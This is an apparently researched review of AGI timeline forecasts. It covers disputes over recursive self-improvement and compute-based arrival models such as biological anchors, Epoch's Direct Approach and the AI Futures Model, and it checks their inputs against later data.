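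A reader who used AI at work every day replied that this was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, conceded much of the point. He said that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize Problem still can't do his video editor's job. His forecast requires benchmark gains to carry over to one kind of work, AI research, which would then produce systems better at everything else.

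Cindy Wu, another critic, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't game, then build the data and practice environments to train the model. Patel pointed to the error a model makes when predicting text it has not seen. This error is easy to measure, and progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, is based on it. He also suggested timing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. His better argument is that a method developed to improve a narrow score can be useful far beyond it. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for generating images too.

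That answers part of Wu's objection. Prediction error is a good guide to pretraining, but someone still has to decide how to score judgement, reliability and the other qualities that AI lacks in ordinary jobs. The comparison with mathematics is also weak, because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take a large and expensive experiment, and the result may not hold for a bigger model.

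### Whether current methods are enough

In 2025 the usual argument for later dates was that AI lacked some basic ability that more training of the same kind would not supply. In a June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel called *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job, a "huge bottleneck". In an October interview on the podcast, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put AGI a decade away. In November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

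Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cited AI companies' own spending as evidence for this view. The companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If a system that learned like a person were close, it could pick up such skills on the job, and there would be little point in teaching them beforehand.

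In 2026, the fast camp replies that current methods only have to produce AI that can do AI research, which will then find whatever else is needed for AGI. Patel again uses the transformer as an example. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had already seen that attention, one of its main ingredients, helped carry information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, it was delayed because nobody had combined the existing ideas, and current AI is good at combining known ideas and trying them persistently.

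Better training data is a second example. Patel funded a study by the Princeton student Jerry Han of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In the study, data accounted for more of the improvement in pretraining than model design did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text generation. Machine-learning researchers can work on both without expertise in any other field, so an automated researcher might be able to do the same.

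Both examples involve improving or combining things people already had. They are good evidence that much useful research is of this kind, but they can't show that continual learning will be achieved the same way. If continual learning needs an idea as new as the fields of mathematics Ord has in mind, the 2025 doubts still apply. Sutskever's forecast of a new age of research is compatible with either outcome, because it doesn't specify who will do the research or how quickly.

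### AI research that speeds itself up

The dispute that most affects near-term dates is about what happens once AI does most AI research. Patel hosted a discussion on 27 November between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). They agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought the situation was serious enough that society needs a plan, whichever of them is right about the odds.

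Erdil traced the main difference to the *software-only singularity*, in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses it far more efficiently to improve AI, and this loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it runs out. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence so far did not justify a higher one. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, after which weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly.

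Like Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks very fast change is likely enough to plan for. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Erdil appears to have shortened his forecast. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu put AGI about three decades away. His forecasts use different labels, so the size of the change is uncertain, but 2040 is only 14 years away.

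The best evidence for the fast side comes from inside the companies. Patel reports that METR spent three months embedded at Anthropic and concluded that the company's rate of progress on well-scoped tasks was twice that of a year before. METR thought that Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not let METR share many important data points, and that a company about to sell shares gains from appearing to accelerate. The post still argues that AI is already improving itself in a crude way.

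Twice the old pace is a large change, but ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. The measured speed-up does not show whether progress will accelerate that much, because the early data would look much the same for a one-off gain as for the start of a loop. A one-off gain could resemble the gain from giving every researcher a better computer. A loop requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers use up the easier ideas first.

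The main argument for a stall is that researchers are only one input. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after companies automate research. Some steps have to wait for the results of others. If such steps take up a tenth of a project's time and nobody can speed them up, even unlimited researchers could make the project at most ten times faster. A 20-fold speed-up would require that share to be at most a twentieth.

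Experiments also need computing power. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, raises the problem of methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, including the transformer. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed pool of chips would each have little computing power, and might discard the next such method because it looked useless in a small test. Davidson doubts that a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion, or that AI would excel in the lab but fail in the real world. The companies hold much of the data that would settle these questions, and the podcast argues for publishing it.

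### Physical, legal and organisational limits

People who agree on what AI will be able to do still disagree about how large its effects will be. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for economic forecasts, then asked again assuming AI followed a slow, moderate or rapid scenario much like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

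The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median forecast for annual US economic growth was 2.5%, only slightly above the typical official and private forecasts of about 2%. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of just 3.5% by 2050, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55%. That growth rate has a precedent in the years after the Second World War and is far short of the tenfold acceleration that one common definition of transformative AI requires.

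Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses and shortages of infrastructure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat developing new methods, building products on them and using those products as separate processes that move at different speeds. Hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm adopt new tools cautiously. Organisations also have to rearrange their work before they gain much from the tools, so on this view a better model does little to bring those gains sooner.

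The opposing argument comes from models of economic growth. Karger and colleagues cite a review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates research as well as production. Higher output then funds more machines, which produce more ideas, and growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of such explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil therefore expects AGI to have larger economic effects than most economists do, although he expects it to arrive later than Kokotajlo does.

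Adoption can also be very fast where developers and users are the same people. Claude's share of research work at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. According to OpenAI, the tenth of its researchers who used internal coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may well apply to hospitals but do very little to slow AI research.

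Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes, such as growth in 2050, came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI rather than about the pace of progress. The same experts may still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

### Pictures of history

These disputes stem from different ideas about which past changes AI resembles. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove many large mammals to extinction. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which transcribes a conversation with Erdil and Besiroglu, compares AI with the industrial revolution,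 understood as simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities rather than just "more horsepower".

None of these comparisons gives a date for AGI. Electricity helps us estimate how long a technology takes to affect productivity once people have it. The arrival of humans suggests what a more capable agent might do, but only if AI systems act as agents with their own goals, which was one of the points the two groups disagreed about.

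In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such pictures of history explain the whole debate better than technical knowledge does. They divide its participants into "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Their clearest example of a transformationalist is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but holds that each gives way to one that improves faster, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends this exponential curve from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, and knowing how language models work would not help anyone decide whether he is right.

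Fisher and Severini based their conclusion on their interpretation of what prominent people had written, and didn't measure anyone's technical knowledge. The adversarial collaboration gives their claim some support, since both sides kept their starting assumptions after dozens of hours of discussion. But all of the concerned participants were domain experts and nine of the 11 sceptics were generalists, so the study can't separate a difference in worldview from a difference in knowledge. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this follows from the group's position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can cite the historical record.

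The 2026 debates fit the claim less well. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think AI could transform the world, but they disagree on a technical question, how much progress a fixed supply of chips can support. Patel moved his date by years in about three months, citing recent events rather than a new view of history. But he had already called himself "explosively bullish" about the long term in December 2025, so he changed his date without changing camps. Fisher and Severini's claim therefore seems about right for whether someone expects AI to transform society at all, but much weaker for the dates given by people who do expect it.

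### What the next few years could settle

Evidence should arrive soonest in the dispute over self-accelerating research. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Such an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to one, while its absence would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to one, which is useful but far from decisive. More detailed data from AI companies could show sooner whether each gain in research speed is leading to another.

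Some of the dispute about real work can also be tested. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Beating the games would come close to meeting one of Patel's proposed measures, though beating a game after long practice is easier than learning it as quickly as a person does. If AI still can't edit Patel's videos after several more large gains on benchmarks, the case for a missing ability will be stronger.

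Changes of mind are weaker evidence than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how many people reconsidered their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. To the extent that they were reacting to the same report, their new dates don't independently confirm it. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture around the leading companies amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. Participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have given weight to other people's opinions too, since whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative crux for both groups.

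Most of that study's questions resolve in 2030, and the results will show which group was better at short-range forecasting. Disputes about economic effects will take much longer to settle. The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario can be tested only if AI progress matches that scenario by 2030, and their growth and employment figures are for 2050.

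## Models that compute an arrival date

Some forecasters calculate an arrival date instead of judging it directly. They estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI or transformative AI, project how quickly developers' compute will grow, and find the year when developers will have enough. Critics can change one input and see how far the date moves, which they can't do with a survey answer. Four such models have been especially influential since 2020, and enough time has passed to check some of the older models' inputs.

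### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the first of these models, usually known as "biological anchors", in 2020 while working for Open Philanthropy. The writer Scott Alexander reviews its record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she used comparisons with biology. The main ones assume that the AI does about as much computing per second as a human brain. The total for training then depends on how long the AI has to act before it learns whether it succeeded. Learning from a project that lasts years takes millions of times more computing per example than learning from a task that lasts seconds. Another comparison adds up the computing done by every animal nervous system over the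 course of evolution, which is more than 10^40 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and combined them.

She then projected the compute available for the largest training run in each future year by multiplying the amount a developer would be willing to spend by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Multiplying the result by the gain from algorithmic progress gives effective compute. The arrival date for each possible requirement is the year effective compute reaches it. The weights assigned to the requirements turn these dates into a probability distribution, whose median fell in the early 2050s.

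The time until effective compute reaches the requirement is the gap between them in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at about 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(3.6) = 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, until about 2042. Cotra's median was later because she expected growth in spending to slow and because some of her requirements were much more than 12 orders of magnitude away. At this growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

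### Letting AI speed up the trend

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's comparison of available compute with required compute, but allows AI to increase the supply before AGI arrives. His report for Open Philanthropy estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value in 2020. As developers cross that gap, AI takes over more work, including research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Impressive early systems also attract more investment.

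The calculation uses a *semi-endogenous growth model* from economics, in which ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain a steady pace of progress. AI adds to that effort. In the interactive version of the model, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If AI does all the research, any figure above one allows the software-only singularity discussed in the previous section, because each doubling of efficiency then leads to more than one further doubling.

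Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that counting the work of these earlier systems shortens timelines. According to Alexander, counting it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### How the inputs turned out

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020. Alexander used it to check both Cotra's model and Davidson's. Both had come close on spending and price-performance, so they had more or less foreseen the enormous build-out of data centres. They had made a small mistake by ignoring the lengthening of training runs. Their larger mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch estimated 3 times. Overall, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had forecast.

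The table shows how long it takes to cover 12 orders of magnitude at different rates. In the two middle rows, only the figure for algorithmic progress changes.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's inputs | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Algorithmic progress at 1.7x | 4.7x | 18.0 |
| Algorithmic progress at 3x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| All of Epoch's estimates | 10.7x | 11.7 |

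Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of the 9.9 excess years. The 1.7x in the second row is the rate in Cotra's main source, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the compute needed halved every 16 months.

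Cotra assumed slower progress than this for two reasons. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure the improvement. Such a model might also need advances in several separate skills, such as vision, language and movement. These arguments were sensible, but they made the forecast less accurate, and it would have been much too slow even without them. AlexNet's level of performance had become easy to reach by 2019, and later research found that efficiency improves far faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

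Crox's own post compares growth of about 12x a year with an original forecast of only 2.5x. The higher figures in the two comparisons nearly agree, since 12x a year covers the same distance in 11.1 years. Both use 3x for algorithms. Crox combined that with Epoch's overall estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while Alexander's table gets 3.6x by multiplying separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs. (Cotra and Davidson coincidentally also expected 3.6x, but for effective compute.) The lower figures differ more. The 2.5x comes from the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which the compute devoted to training grows by about 1.9x a year, software improves by about 1.25x and chips become more efficient only slowly.

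Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox updates it with Epoch's measured trends. Crox's post shows that those trends account for only part of the change. On their own, they moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though Crox admitted that this figure was hard to ground in data. It would mean that full automation was much closer than Davidson had thought, so Crox cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The two changes together gave late 2028. The 2030 that Alexander quotes is the mean of three scenarios that Crox then worked out, with full automation in 2026, in 2027–28 and in 2035.

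### Two objections to the method

Cotra's critics in 2020 and 2021 did not yet have these figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thought the whole approach was mistaken. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky had no confidence in the anchors and expected a new AI method to make the calculation irrelevant, because a real change of method would not resemble a steady gain in efficiency. He also argued that if current methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. He therefore expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra said, whether or not deep learning was enough.

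Alexander replies that the trends have mostly held. The biggest break he finds is the arrival around 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer, and he considers it too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. This is debatable, because Cotra's model counts only the compute used in training, while models that reason at length gain ability from compute used after training. But her date would look too late even without a new method, because deep learning itself improved much faster than she had assumed.

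Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the dates. He leaves open whether this shows that averaging worked or that Cotra was lucky. Luck seems to have played a large part, because the extreme anchors missed in opposite directions by many orders of magnitude and nothing in the method ensured that their errors would cancel out.

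The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mainly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for enough decades, even an absurdly large requirement becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background conditions, and that the model is still useful for calculating the date if this one holds. Nostalgebraist's more lasting point, made almost in passing, was that a long and careful report could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. His example was the estimate of algorithmic progress, which rested on a single paper about image recognition.

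Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that Cotra had treated the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values instead of giving each a range. Her model therefore allowed for a lot of uncertainty about how much compute would be needed, but very little about how soon that requirement would be met. It gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date that many forecasters now give as their median.

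### How fast do algorithms improve?

Later estimates vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6x, but its results for different families of models run from 1x (no progress) to 50x. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, covering 12 orders of magnitude would take 21.6 years at 1x, nine years at 6x and just over five at 50x, so the uncertainty about this one input spans most of the range of serious timelines.

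The 6x estimate comes from putting many models on a common scale of ability, then separating the effect of more training compute from the effect of a later release date. At a fixed amount of compute, the best models gained 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate rose to 9x when the analysis included only the models with the best algorithms at each date.

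That separation is difficult because the historical data don't come from an experiment. The companies with the best methods may also buy the most compute, and a statistical model can easily credit one with the effect of the other. Better methods can also help more on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements by training small models with and without them. For models at the level of a small transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. When extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 352, which was 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

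A single invention can look like progress every year if its advantage grows with scale. If researchers had stopped improving the transformer in 2018 and developers had only trained bigger versions of it, its advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and this would have counted as algorithmic progress in the usual calculation. The models above multiply compute by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent. If the gains from algorithms depend on scale, a slowdown in spending would slow both algorithmic progress and the growth of compute.

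Estimates also differ in what they include. Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that improvements to the core learning method have reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers used it. That is about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's much-criticised figure. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and his numbers are rough.

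Byrnes's best example is nanochat, a small language model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that cheaper hardware may account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, running the hardware more efficiently for 2.5, and better data for 8. By this breakdown, algorithms improved about 1.3-fold a year if only learning methods are counted, or 1.9-fold if everything except hardware is. Because GPT-2's level has long been easy to reach, even the higher rate may understate progress at the frontier, as happened with AlexNet.

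Byrnes also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, but they are hard to connect, so the share of chip capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold gain from software, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be wrong to multiply by 1.5 as well.

Some gains come after pretraining, such as from teaching a model to use tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute in pretraining grows more than tenfold a year. An informal estimate by Anthropic puts the gain from later stages at another threefold, which brings the total above thirtyfold. It makes sense for an AGI forecast to include everything that improves the final system, but the effective compute required for AGI must then be defined in the same way. A modeller who counts only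 pretraining in the requirement but assumes thirtyfold yearly growth will get a date that is much too early.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, introduced in 2023, changes the way of estimating the requirement. It replaces the biological comparisons with a *scaling law*, an equation for how a language model's error in predicting text falls as the model grows:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

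Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D increase, and together they measure how far the model's writing differs from human writing.

The smaller this difference, the more text a judge must read to tell the machine from a human. Epoch AI therefore asks how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing a judge couldn't tell from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI reasons that a model that could write such a paper could probably do the science as well.

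Real judges are less observant than a perfect statistical judge, and Epoch's median guess is that they need 53 times as much text. A model that has to fool a person for 5,600 tokens would then need to fool the perfect judge for only about 105. Under the scaling law, passing for ten times as long takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so the factor of 53 lowers the compute requirement by about 11 orders of magnitude. Epoch's argument is cleaner than the biological anchors it replaced, but it still depends on a judgement of similar importance. The factor came from a poll of Epoch's own staff, and Epoch calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

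Epoch treats the resulting compute requirement as a soft upper limit and adjusts it downwards, because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating human writing. The rest of the model resembles Cotra's, but with ranges instead of fixed growth rates. A computer draws a value for each input, checks when effective compute passes the requirement, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is the share of runs in which effective compute passes the requirement by that year.

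### One model, three sets of inputs

Researchers could use Epoch's model, the Direct Approach, to see how much disagreement comes from inputs alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. They forecast, among other things, spending on the largest AI training run and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Rose Hadshar and the institute put these forecasts into the model and kept Epoch's values for the compute requirement and the price of computing.

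| | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.6–4.5x | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

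The same equations gave medians 29 years apart when used with Epoch's inputs and the XPT forecasters' inputs. Different assumptions about spending growth contributed most to the gap, closely followed by those about algorithmic progress. Epoch mostly extended past trends and had access to newer research. Many XPT forecasters thought that training costs had levelled off at around $10 million, that developers were running short of data, or that the technology industry was about to cut back. They finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and their spending forecasts have since proved far too low. About a third of the XPT's experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk.

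The last two rows are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters' own inputs imply a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly.

The two figures differ largely because they describe different events. The model's arrival date is when someone could first afford to train a sufficiently capable system. The XPT question was whether world output in some year would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Growth that fast requires people to build the system, use it throughout the economy and overcome the physical and legal obstacles to growth. The economists' forecasts in the previous section showed that people can expect very capable AI but only modest growth.

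The forecasters also never endorsed Epoch's requirement, because the tournament ended before Epoch published the model. To hold both views consistently, a superforecaster would have to believe that passing the model's threshold by 2070 has only about a 7% chance of leading to such growth by then (3.75 / 53). For the experts, the figure is about 25%. A sceptic about explosive growth could defend 7%, but nobody asked the forecasters for this probability, and it seems unlikely that many had worked it out.

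The direct answers are also somewhat inconsistent. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%. In the follow-up survey, they gave 3.75% for the same event by 2070, even though it must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 3.75% and 53%, so carelessness about small probabilities can't be the main explanation for that gap.

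Epoch's median has also moved, and is now 2029. The model gives a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084. The main revision, in October 2023, raised the growth rates for spending and algorithms. Epoch had projected spending from the trend in only the very largest training runs, but decided that the trend in all significant runs was a better guide. That change in the choice of data accounts for a large part of the seven-year shift.

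### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model. Like Cotra's model, it works with effective compute, but it uses what AI can already do to estimate how much is needed. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's first version, the forecasters chose the METR time horizon that such a system would need and extended the trend in time horizons to that point. After this milestone, the model follows the automation of *research taste* (the skill of choosing which experiments to run) and the resulting feedback on AI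 progress.

The project has published its forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder at each revision:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | mostly new evidence |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new methods, with similar results |

The first revision put full automation of coding about three years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mostly because of the assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. The change corrected the modelling and was not a response to disappointing progress. Lifland had already set his own median for a slightly harder milestone at 2030, more than a year after the old model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes he could not identify.

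In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, citing an improved version of METR's measurements and results from three new models. Based on this data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him rather than because of new data. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so it may account for about a third of his 18-month shift.

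By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons, since nobody knows which length corresponds to full automation or whether the trend will steepen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2x and thought that the part above 1x was doubling every five months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x, that part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

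All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The same person chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it, although they tried not to look at the results first. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also remained more than two years apart, even though they used the same model and data. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

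The August update also specified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. The forecasters had not always agreed on this before, so forecasts from before and after the update are not perfectly comparable.

The largest recent shift came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the METR report on Anthropic discussed in the previous section. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in progress to about twice the historical rate, which implies that AI alone had sped progress up about 1.7-fold. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in use, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows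 development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This was a response to new evidence. The forecasters kept the model and its inputs unchanged but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date in the remaining futures was February 2027. It was later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold.

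Discarding simulations in this way works well when a model is broadly right but uncertain. This model gave what happened such a low probability that the few remaining simulations may have matched it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of these relied on Anthropic's figures for automation or on what its staff said about their productivity. METR's estimate is uncertain too, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold and the same share of it were due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2-fold, which would have given the forecasters much less reason for surprise.

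## Past predictions checked against what happened

People have been predicting when AI will arrive since 1950, and many of their dates have passed, so analysts can check those predictions against what happened. When a model's predicted date is still far off, analysts can still check its inputs.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) categorised 95 predictions about AI and compared how far ahead each one placed AI's arrival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather the predictions, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

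Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the similar observation that forecasts always put AI about 30 years away. A date that far off is close enough to interest an audience but too distant for anyone to ask which current research will produce AI. The clustering doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, since someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030 and could still be right. But if predictors had been working from evidence, the typical distance should have changed over the decades.

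The paper is best known for its claim that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this claim to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public dataset did not sort people into experts and non-experts. When AI Impacts compared narrower groups, it found that AGI researchers seemed more optimistic than other AI researchers. The correction does not show that experts are more accurate, because human-level AI hasn't arrived and neither group's predictions of it can be checked yet.

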